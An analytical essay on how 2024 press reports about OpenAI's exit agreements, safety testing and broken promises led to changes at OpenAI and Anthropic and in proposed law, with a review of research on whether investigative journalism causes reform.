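# What reporting on AI lab safety lapses changed at the companies and in law

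## What was reported about safety at AI companies in 2024, and who could act on it?

Between May and July 2024, journalists published stories about safety at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They relied on leaked contracts, anonymous staff and a few former employees who gave their names. They reported that OpenAI had used departing workers' pay to keep them from criticising it, had given a safety team far less computing power than it had promised, had kept a security breach from the public and had rushed the safety tests of a new model. OpenAI apologised for the contracts and denied cutting corners on the tests. It did not respond to the story about computing power when that was published.

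In 2024, AI companies in the United States were working largely in what the Washington Post (2024) called a "legal vacuum". Whether a story had any consequence therefore depended on who chose to respond and what powers they had.

### What the companies had promised

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. A summary by the privacy group EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), lists testing before release, sharing information about risks and spending on cybersecurity first. The companies also agreed to publish "transparency reports" on what their systems could and could not do, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies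 joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Where the commitments mentioned particular systems, they covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, a limit that the think tank CNAS (2023) noted in the accompanying document. This excluded products already on sale. According to the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody could enforce them in the meantime, as VentureBeat pointed out in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 and called on Congress to legislate, but it had not done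 so by the summer of 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could still act indirectly, because it can pursue deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise to its customers may be open to that charge.

OpenAI had added pledges of its own. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. That autumn it announced a "preparedness" team to test new models for catastrophic risks, under a framework that provided for outside auditors if the risks looked high enough. It also ran a "deployment safety board" with Microsoft to review models before release. OpenAI had written all these rules itself and could rewrite them. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Washington Post, "We have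 no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed."

### What staff were free to say

There were no inspectors on site, so outsiders learned whether a company kept such promises mainly from the people who worked there. Two kinds of contract limited what those people could say, and press reports often call both "NDAs". A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing non-public information, so someone bound only by it may call a former employer reckless but may not publish its test results. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it rests entirely on public facts, such as repeating a complaint that has already appeared in a newspaper.

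Such a contract is only as strong as the penalty behind it, and at a start-up the penalty can be very large. Employees there often receive most of their expected pay as equity, a share in the company's value. Equity "vests" on a schedule, and employees regard vested equity as theirs. But OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. As Vox explained, they had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges and whose terms it sets. A company can therefore pressure someone who leaves by threatening to cancel their equity or by excluding them from these sales.

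Whistleblower protection law prohibits punishing or silencing a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger, but it covers only specified kinds of reports made to specified recipients. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, forbids companies to impede anyone from talking to the agency about possible securities violations, as Bloomberg Law noted in *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). California law mainly protected people who reported breaches of state law, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Neither protected workers who reported a danger that broke no law.

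Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that in 2022 Microsoft had tried out an early OpenAI model on users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesman disputed this at the time, in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted. Even if Kokotajlo was right in every detail, Microsoft would have skipped a procedure that the two companies had created and no statute required. An employee who took the matter to a state official would have had no crime to report and probably no protection.

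Legislators can close such gaps one subject at a time. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, lets workers speak about harassment and discrimination even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement, but no equivalent law existed for the risks of AI.

### The stories of May to July 2024

The first stories came out in the week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two leaders of the Superalignment team, left OpenAI.

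- May 17, Vox. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for life, on pain of losing vested equity, reported Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*.
- May 18, Vox (the story's web address has May 17). Safety-minded employees had lost faith in Sam Altman, the chief executive, and at least five besides Sutskever and Leike had quit or lost their jobs since November 2023, according to Samuel (2024), in *I lost trust*.
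- May 21, Fortune. The Superalignment team never received anything close to its 20 percent, six sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.
- May 22, Vox. Leaked documents with executives' signatures on them cast doubt on the leadership's claim that it had not known of the equity threat, Vox reported.
- June 4, New York Times. A group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy.
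- July 4, New York Times. A hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023, and executives told staff but neither the public nor the FBI, according to the text in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).
- July 12, Washington Post. Testers had squeezed the safety evaluation of a new model, GPT-4o, into a single week to meet a launch date.
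- July 13, Washington Post. Whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

The May 22 story is the best supported of these, because Vox printed the key documents and anyone could compare the signatures with the apologies. The Fortune story relies mainly on six anonymous sources, the hacking story on two and the testing story on three. The testing story is considerably stronger because a member of OpenAI's preparedness team conceded that the schedule had been tight, while insisting that a week was enough. Samuel's story is mostly about trust and motive, which are hard to check from outside.

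All eight stories are about OpenAI because the leaks came from there, so they are poor evidence that other companies behaved better. Google employees, for example, had sued the company over its confidentiality terms.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On the day of the June story, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The letter is dated June 4, and Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, cited it with that date in a letter to OpenAI, but a California legislative committee's paper dates it June 2.

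Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six, including all four current employees, stayed anonymous. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers, endorsed the letter.

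The signatories began with risks that the companies had themselves acknowledged, including human extinction. They argued that the companies know more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, yet have only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public. The companies have a financial reason to avoid oversight, and special corporate structures, such as the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, are not enough to counter it. Until governments step in, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal acts, while many of these risks are not yet regulated.

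They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by touching vested economic benefits;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those bodies and with the public as long as they protect trade secrets;
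4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request was the most radical, since it would have excused some breaches of a confidentiality agreement. The signatories accepted that staff should try a proper anonymous channel first once one existed, but wanted them to remain free to go public until then. OpenAI had already partly met the first request by saying in May that it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. The other three requests had more to do with confidentiality, which that promise did not cover.

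In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton was unimpressed by the evidence. He observed that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times was the India test, which Microsoft denied, and that the signatories said little about what safe development would look like. He also suggested that their agreements might have forbidden them to say more. Both points seem right. The letter is weak evidence that OpenAI was doing something dangerous, but its four requests do not depend on that, because they concern how anyone would find out if it were.

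### Who could respond

OpenAI's leaders could act fastest. Without anyone else's approval, they could rewrite contracts, release people from old ones, lengthen a testing schedule or give a team more chips. They could reverse any of these decisions just as easily, unless they had bound themselves by contract. The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

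Altman came back largely because most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless he returned, which showed that they had leverage when they acted together. Newton's account suggests that one reason they used it to bring him back was that their equity was worth far more if the company carried on as a conventional start-up. Employees with safety concerns were a minority. They could argue internally, resign, leak or sign letters, and most of those choices put money or a job at risk.

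Members of Congress could question companies by letter, but a company faced no penalty for ignoring them. Five senators sent Altman twelve questions in a U.S. Senate letter dated July 22, 2024, whose footnotes cite seven of the eight stories listed above. Grassley followed on August 1 with a request for records, including copies of any revised agreements. A committee could compel an answer by issuing a subpoena, but Grassley, as the senior member of the minority party on his committee, could not do that alone. Congress could also have made the voluntary commitments law, which would have required majorities in both chambers and the president's signature.

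Regulators had real penalties at their disposal but a narrow subject. The SEC could investigate and fine a company whose contracts got in the way of reports to the agency; J.P. Morgan had paid $18 million in January 2024 for breaking the same rule. The complaint against OpenAI fitted that power closely. It alleged four faults in the agreements, set out in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a summary by the whistleblowers' own law firm:

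- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC;
- a duty to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities;
- secrecy about agreements that themselves broke securities law;
- a waiver of the rewards that Congress had set aside for whistleblowers.

The SEC could rule on all of these without deciding whether GPT-4o was safe, and it had no authority to order a longer test.

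Courts can strike down an unlawful contract term or award damages for it, but only after somebody sues. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer, won a $27 million settlement for Google employees in December 2023 over claims that the company's confidentiality rules blocked whistleblowing. He told the Washington Post that employers sometimes accept the risk of litigation because a leak can cost them far more.

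That left the states, especially California, where OpenAI has its headquarters and where an AI safety bill was already pending. A state legislature can create new legal duties and extend whistleblower protection to people who report dangers that are still legal. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to require safety testing of the most expensive AI models, and had told start-up founders that he had no confidence in the federal government to act. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, the same month Vox published its first stories. The Assembly could still amend it and had until August 31 to send it to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had not said whether he would sign it.

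## How can one tell whether a news story caused a change?

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months before Vox published its first story about OpenAI's contracts, so the story cannot have caused the bill, though it may have affected what legislators later did with it. Most claims about the effects of journalism are harder to judge, because the change comes after the story and looks like a response to it.

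A story caused a change if, without it, the change would not have happened, or would have come later or in a weaker form. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the story, but researchers who study hundreds of companies can compare those exposed to press scrutiny with similar ones that were not. For a single company or law, one has to work from dates and documents.

### Five checks

1. What was in place before the story? The company may already have planned the change, or a legislator may already have drafted it. The story can account only for the difference between the earlier plan and the final result.
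2. How soon did the change follow? If a company reverses a policy within days, few other causes have had time to act. A law that passes a year later has many possible causes. Speed can also mislead, since an organisation that acts overnight may have had the change ready.
3. Does a document by the decision-maker cite the story? Internal emails and minutes from the time are the best evidence. Public statements are weaker, because politicians like to cite a newspaper in support of what they already wanted, and companies seldom credit a journalist with changing their minds.
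4. What else was pushing the same way? Lawsuits, regulators, competitors, staff and investors are the usual candidates. If one of them would have been enough alone, the story may have added nothing.
5. Did the change survive? Somebody has to look again once public attention has moved on. This check has little to do with cause. It concerns how much the change was worth.

A change is lasting if it can be traced to a story and was still in force, and open to checking, when last examined. A story is absorbed if it drew a denial, an apology or a restated promise but no observable change. Some cases are neither, as when a company changes a rule and later drops it. An absorbed story may still be true, and may even have made managers more careful, but outsiders cannot measure that effect.

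### An invented case

Suppose a newspaper reports on March 3 that a ferry company has not held a lifeboat drill for two years. On March 24 the company announces monthly drills. The editor takes credit for the change, which is reasonable based on the dates alone.

Then a lawsuit reveals the company's files. In January, the insurer had refused to renew the company's cover on April 1 unless the company held monthly drills, and in February the managers had hired instructors. According to the minutes of their March meeting, the directors discussed the insurer at length and never mentioned the newspaper. The drills would have begun in April without the article. At most, the article prompted the company to announce them in public. The drills are still going a year later, but that isn't evidence that the article caused them, because the insurer still requires them.

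If the insurer had instead asked for only two drills a year, and a manager had written in a March 5 email that two would look bad after the article and the company should hold twelve, the article would have caused ten of the twelve drills. Legislation often works this way, in that the bill already existed and a story may be the reason for one of its clauses.

### How investigations reach officials

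In the usual picture of investigative journalism, a story outrages the public, the public demands reform and officials give in. A group of researchers connected with Northwestern University in Chicago tested this in the 1980s. Journalists told them about investigations before publication, so they could interview members of the public and officials before and after a story came out.

*Media and agenda setting* (Cook, Tyler and colleagues, 1983) studied the effects of a single media event. Both the public and government policymakers came to see the issue as more important, but the change in public opinion did not seem to cause the change in policy, which came from journalists and government staff working together. *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1987) examined a later case about toxic waste and found that the disclosures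 had little effect on the public but did change policymakers' attitudes.

*The Journalism of Outrage* (Protess, Cook and colleagues, 1992) covers six investigations. Kramer explains in a review of the book, *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, that public opinion and policy did not consistently move together. Policy sometimes changed without a public outcry and sometimes stayed the same despite one. In most of the six cases, officials announced reforms before the journalists had finished publishing. The officials had learned of the findings from the reporters and preferred to appear as part of the solution.

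This complicates the second check, because a reform that comes a week before a story may still be due to the reporting if the reporter had already called the agency for comment. It also means that a lack of public anger is poor evidence that a story had no effect. But six cases cannot show how often investigations work, and the researchers did not compare them with similar problems that journalists had not investigated.

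### How often investigations lead to anything

For his book *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the Stanford University economist James T. Hamilton tried to count the effects of investigative reporting. He used 12,000 entries, from 1979 to 2010, to the prize competitions of Investigative Reporters and Editors, an American journalists' association. Nearly 15 percent of the entries mentioned that the work had led to investigations by others, he told the Columbia Journalism Review (*Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, 2017). About 6 percent led to resignations, 4 percent to indictments, 3 percent to firings and slightly more than 1 percent to new laws.

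These figures are probably too high for investigative stories in general, since journalists enter their best work and describe its results themselves. But the figures also leave out laws passed after the entry deadline. New laws are still clearly a rare result, and anyone who says that a story produced one needs good evidence.

Some reporters do far better than the average. Pat Stith of the News & Observer in North Carolina carried out more than 300 investigations, and Hamilton credits him with 31 new state laws, or about one for every ten investigations. Stith covered one state for decades, so he may have had the kind of working contact with officials that the Northwestern group described.

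Documents also seem to matter. About 14 percent of all entries involved requests for government records, but the share was about 40 percent among stories that triggered a policy review, Hamilton told the American Press Institute. The records may have made those stories more persuasive, but reporters may also request records mainly for stories that are already serious.

Hamilton then estimated what a few investigations were worth. In the journalism magazine Nieman Reports, he describes a Washington Post series on police shootings in Washington, D.C. Officers shot 32 people in 1998, 12 fatally. After the series, the police chief tightened the rules on firing at people in cars and added 100,000 hours of training. In 1999 officers shot 11 people, four fatally. Hamilton valued the eight fewer deaths at $9.2 million each, subtracted the cost of the training, and divided the result by the $487,000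 the Post had spent on the series. He got over $140 of benefit for each dollar of reporting.

The series probably did cause the reforms, since they came quickly and dealt with what the Post had reported. The $140 figure is much less certain, because it depends on the series having caused the whole fall in deaths from one year to the next. The Post had itself found that the surge in shootings coincided with the hiring of many new officers and the arrival of a new pistol, so shootings might have fallen anyway as those officers gained experience. A comparison with a similar city where no newspaper had investigated would have helped to settle this, but Hamilton's calculation does not include one.

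### Studies of companies with a comparison

Comparisons of this kind exist for companies in other industries. The best known is in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales, 2008). *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* examined whether coverage in the British and American press made Russian companies more likely to reverse corporate governance violations, in which the people who control a company abuse its other shareholders. It covered violations between 1999 and 2002.

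Comparing abuses that got more coverage with those that got less would mislead, because the worst abuses attract the most articles and also the most pressure of other kinds. The Hermitage Fund, an investment fund, lobbied journalists to write about abuses, so a company in which it held shares could expect more coverage than another company whose conduct was just as bad. The study therefore used the fund's holdings at the start of the period to isolate coverage that did not depend on how bad a violation was. One more article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised the chance that a violation would be reversed by five percentage points, according to Zingales's summary in a post with the same title as the paper. Coverage worked only when the conduct broke widely accepted social norms.

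Five points is a substantial effect, but it also means that a single article rarely decided the outcome. The method also has a weakness, because if Hermitage pressured its companies in private as well, some of the effect came from the fund rather than the press.

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines how companies behave after local reporters disappear. It covers 26,450 violations of federal rules by 10,647 facilities, such as plants and shops, that belonged to 1,383 listed companies. Between 2003 and 2015, 33 daily newspapers closed near 1,357 of these facilities. The paper compares the records of those facilities in the three years before and after a closure with the records of facilities in places without one. Violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent, so the main change was that violations became more serious. The average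 closure added about $1.2 million in penalties over three years.

Economic decline might both close a town's newspaper and lead its employers to cut corners, but Heese and colleagues give good evidence that this doesn't explain the rise in violations after closures. The rise appeared mainly in counties with only one local newspaper and at companies that the local press had covered heavily. It also followed closures linked to the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers and had no obvious influence on how companies ran their factories. The study covers only violations that regulators detected, so if newspapers also help regulators find violations, the true increase was larger than the measured one.

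Other research on closures found similar effects. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* reports that local firms became more likely to misstate their finances after the Wall Street Journal closed its Boston bureau in 2009. Brad Greenwood and Ted Matherly found more political corruption after local newspapers closed, according to George Mason University's *Are US news deserts hothouses of corruption* (2024). However, Heese and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Core and others, who found that companies did not change executive pay in response to press coverage.

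Publicity can also affect companies that no story mentions. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, began to issue press releases about facilities that had broken its rules, using a cutoff to decide which cases to publicise. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the violations. After a press release, other companies within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. OSHA would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same reduction. But companies improved only where they faced a threat of union action, which suggests that they worried more about their own workers than about their public reputation.

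The study most relevant to AI companies is about social media. Marchal, Hoes and colleagues (2025), in *How Negative Media Coverage Impacts Platform Governance*, matched 19,560 news articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube with 252 changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community rules between 2007 and 2021. Sustained negative coverage predicted changes to the rules. However, the study had no equivalent of the Hermitage portfolio or the OSHA cutoff to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the scandal that prompted it. It also measured changes to written rules, which companies may not enforce.

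### What carries over to AI companies

The numbers from Heese and colleagues' study do not apply to AI companies. The study had 1,357 facilities that lost a newspaper, whereas only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. It also excludes private companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in 2024. Finally, it relies on penalties recorded by federal agencies, but in 2024 no agency kept a record of safety lapses at AI companies, so there was no count to compare before and after a story.

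There is also no good comparison group. One could compare OpenAI with AI companies that journalists wrote less about, but those companies read the same stories. If they quietly rewrote their own contracts to avoid similar coverage, as the employers near a publicised OSHA violation fixed problems in their own workplaces, the comparison would understate the reporting's effect.

The hardest problem is that leaks, staff pressure and advocacy tend to happen together. An employee who gives a document to a reporter may also sign an open letter, hire a lawyer and talk to a senator's office in the same month. In Russia, the researchers could partly separate the effect of the press from other pressures because they knew which shares Hermitage held. Nothing similar is available for AI companies. One can still sometimes tell what effect publication had, for example if managers had known about a complaint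 for months and acted only after it was published. Without such a record, one can conclude only that the story was part of the pressure.

The mechanisms in these studies are more likely to apply to AI labs than the numbers are. If the Russian result holds, reporting should work best against conduct that almost everyone thinks wrong, such as threatening to take back pay people have already earned, and less well in disputes over how long a safety test should last. Johnson's result suggests that a company will respond more readily when its own workers can make trouble over the issue. Judging by Hamilton's counts, reporting should lead to more inquiries than laws. The Northwestern group found that reforms often grew out of contact between reporters and officials, so officials' letters, bill analyses and hearing papers are a better place to look for a story's influence than opinion polls.

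## Why did OpenAI release former staff from their agreements?

On May 23, 2024, six days after Vox's first story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would no longer hold them to their promises not to criticise the company. The reporting was very probably the main reason. OpenAI's managers said they had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and some departing employees had already refused to sign, but the company had not announced any release. Current employees then learned from the story what they would have to sign when they left.

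### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI gave its staff "units", a claim on future profits, instead of ordinary shares. Staff held these units through a company called Aestas. A quarter of each grant normally vested after a year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Three documents, which Vox published with its second story, determined whether people kept their vested units after leaving.

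In a letter to people who resigned in 2024, OpenAI (2024) told them that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep those units. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, listed as general counsel, signed the letter.

The second document was that agreement, the General Release. A general release is a contract in which one side gives up its legal claims against the other, including claims it does not yet know about. Employers often ask for one in exchange for severance pay. OpenAI offered no new money. In return for signing, the employee kept the units that had already vested. The main terms were these:

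- Claims. The employee gave up claims over discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing, among many others, as far as the law allowed.
- Criticism. The employee could not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to anyone else in a way calculated to harm its reputation. The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements.
- Secrecy. The employee had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family could know, and if one of them talked, the employee was liable.
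- Penalty. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs, on top of any damages.
- Deadline. The offer lapsed unless the employee signed within seven days.

Signatories could still give information to state and federal agencies, though they gave up any money they might receive from a resulting case. They could also speak about sexual harassment and exercise their rights under labour law. But they had no general right to tell journalists or the public that they thought OpenAI was being careless.

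The third document, the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), put the units at risk. Sam Altman signed it on April 10, 2023. If someone left and did not deliver a release within 60 days, their units were reduced to zero, and they had to repay any distributions they had received since leaving. The company could also remove a holder whose continued membership it judged in good faith to be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel their vested units. It could buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time. Nobody could transfer units without its consent, and its manager, another OpenAI company, decided who could sell in a tender offer.

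The 60-day clause required only a release of legal claims and did not mention criticism. But it let OpenAI decide what form of release was acceptable, and OpenAI used that power to add a promise never to criticise the company. A new employee who read the equity papers carefully would have learned about the release but not about that promise.

A court probably would not have enforced these terms. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was giving people only what they had already earned. One former researcher who had signed later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. However, the release sent disputes to private arbitration and made the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Few people would have wanted to challenge it with most of their savings at stake.

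### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and left in the spring of 2024. His vested equity was reportedly worth nearly $2 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

If Kokotajlo signed, he would keep the units, but OpenAI could try to take them back if he later criticised the company, and he could not explain why he was keeping quiet. If he did not sign, he would lose them all after 60 days. He refused because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

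Because Kokotajlo refused to sign the release, its clause keeping the exit terms secret did not bind him. He shared details of the terms with Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story.

Others resisted privately, without success. In emails obtained by Vox, OpenAI staff pushed back when people asked for time to find a lawyer. When one person asked for an extra week, the company said it needed a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

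Most people signed, but a third former employee declined and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. He would still own the units but might never be able to sell them.

### From the first story to the memo

Piper published the first story on Friday, May 17. OpenAI told her that evening that it would not cancel the equity of people who refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a new policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality". Several former employees told her that this would be a big change if true.

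On Saturday, Altman confirmed on X that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that OpenAI had never used it and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". According to Business Insider, he also said that the company would leave the clause out in future. He added that a team had been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him, which meant that former staff who wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI would have had to ask its chief executive.

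Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, sent staff a message that also leaked. He acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that the team "did catch this ~month ago".

Vox published the second story, with the documents, on Wednesday, May 22. Kwon had signed the letter that threatened people's equity, and Altman's signature appeared three times on the signature page of the Aestas agreement. Altman may not have known about the threat, since a chief executive may well sign a long agreement without reading every clause. It is harder to believe that Kwon did not know, because his letter made the threat in a single plain sentence. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly, and Kwon apologised for the distress.

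OpenAI also told Vox, for the same story, that it was contacting former employees to release them from their non-disparagement obligations. It issued a fuller statement that evening and sent the memo the next day. It told former staff, in wording published by CNBC (2024), that "OpenAI has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". This applied whether or not they had signed, so it covered Kokotajlo. OpenAI also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and not to enforce existing non-disparagement or non-solicitation clauses. Non-solicitation clauses restrict former employees from recruiting a company's staff or courting its business partners.

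### What the memo left in place

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees, because OpenAI excepted mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper believed that Ilya Sutskever had such an agreement and that the OpenAI executives who had left to found Anthropic probably did too. If so, the exception applied to few people but included some of those who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

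Confidentiality agreements also stayed in force. Less than two weeks later, current and former employees published an open letter that, according to Platformer, complained about those agreements.

The memo also did not settle who could sell their equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. That statement did not commit OpenAI to keeping the policy, and it did not withdraw the threat OpenAI had made to the man with the lawyer. Five senators asked Altman about tender offers that July. The memo left in place OpenAI's power to buy out former employees whenever it chose.

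The General Release allowed changes to the agreement only in a document signed by both sides, but the memo came from OpenAI alone. Some of the messages said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Even so, OpenAI would have found it very hard to sue anyone after promising hundreds of people in writing that it would not.

### Did the release reach everyone?

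By the end of May, few former staff had publicly confirmed their release. Contributors to an online forum about AI risk listed more than 500 former staff who might have signed, and found only five who had reported being released. At least twelve people on the list worked on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. The contributors thought it was wrong for someone to assess or help regulate OpenAI while under a secret promise not to criticise it.

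Former employees who were still bound could not say so, so the compilers asked everyone else to speak up. They took the idea from "warrant canaries". Some internet companies publish a statement that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and remove it if they receive one, so that readers can infer what happened. In the same way, if most former OpenAI employees announced that they were free, the silence of the rest would suggest that they were still bound.

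The replies suggested that OpenAI had released people unevenly. One person who had worked there in 2017, before it offered equity, had received an email that lifted only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. The secrecy clause still applied, so he could criticise OpenAI but apparently could not disclose that he had been barred from doing so. He asked the company for permission to disclose it, and the company agreed. Others had received messages releasing them from the whole agreement. A few people on the list had never signed anything, so the figure of 500 overstated the number affected.

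Piper joined the discussion and wrote that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". About half a dozen former employees who had been her sources before the memo had all since told her they were free, and many others had confirmed the same. As far as she knew, everyone who had signed after 2019 had received the message, except those with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not always receive it, but those she knew of were released when they wrote to OpenAI's human resources department.

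The doubters replied that the people they were most concerned about, those in policy and evaluation jobs, were mostly still silent. One former employee suggested that some people were taking time to decide what to say, some did not want their names attached to a controversy, and many had no wish to criticise OpenAI anyway.

Piper's evidence is the better of the two. Anyone OpenAI had left out would have had good reason to contact her, and she had invited them to do so anonymously. OpenAI would also have been foolish to announce a general release and then secretly withhold it from people who all knew one another. But her sources were people willing to talk to a reporter, and no outsider has checked the release against a full list of signatories.

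### Anthropic's agreements

Contributors to the same forum soon began discussing Anthropic, which presented itself as the more cautious company. In the summer of 2024, one wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least one employee to promise not to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. An Anthropic employee replied that their own contract contained no such terms. Another contributor pointed out that this was weak evidence, since current OpenAI employees would not have seen their exit agreement either.

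Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, then confirmed part of the allegation. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had never tied these terms to vested equity, had been removing them since June 1, and would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so.

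These terms were much milder than OpenAI's, because severance is extra money and an employee who turned it down lost nothing they had already earned. But a secret promise of silence misleads outsiders in the same way, regardless of what the employee would lose by refusing.

Anthropic began to remove the terms nine days after OpenAI's memo, before anyone had publicly accused it. This looks like the effect Johnson found among employers near a publicised safety violation, though the timing is the main evidence. McCandlish said Anthropic had come to see the terms as conflicting with its mission, and he did not credit the reporting.

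### Why OpenAI gave way

Even on OpenAI's own account, Vox's reporting explains why the company released former staff from agreements they had already signed. The best reason to doubt this is that Altman and Kwon both wrote that the company was already fixing the problem. But Altman described a revision of the standard exit papers, which would have helped people who left later. Neither he nor Kwon mentioned an earlier plan to release people who had already signed, and OpenAI's staff had been pressing people to sign within seven days that same spring. The reporting probably also explains the timing of the new exit papers.

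Legal risk put fairly weak pressure on OpenAI. It had not deterred the company from using the provision since 2019, and when a former employee brought in a lawyer, the company used the tender offers as a threat instead. Publication of the terms increased the risk because any employment lawyer could then read them. But the complaint to the SEC did not become public until July, so it cannot explain OpenAI's announcement in May.

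The refusals to sign probably mattered mostly through the press. Without Kokotajlo's refusal, Piper might not have had a source who was free to describe the terms. On their own, they caused those who refused a great deal of worry and changed nothing for anyone else. The refusals may have drawn the team's attention to the clause in April, around the time Kokotajlo left, but no published record shows whether they did.

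Pressure from current staff is the most serious rival explanation. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since the first story. They had a direct interest because much of their pay was in units, investors valued the company at about $80 billion, and each of them would face the same papers on leaving. Altman also knew they could act together, because most of them had threatened to quit the previous November after the board fired him.

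But most of the staff could not have objected earlier, because the secrecy clause had kept the terms of the exit agreement from them until Vox reported them. The staff pressure was therefore mostly a result of the story. It is also the most likely way the story influenced OpenAI, as research on other industries would suggest.

OpenAI had other problems that week. Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned, the company had broken up their Superalignment team, and the actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice. These events gave its leaders no particular reason to rewrite exit contracts, though they may have made them more eager to end another scandal.

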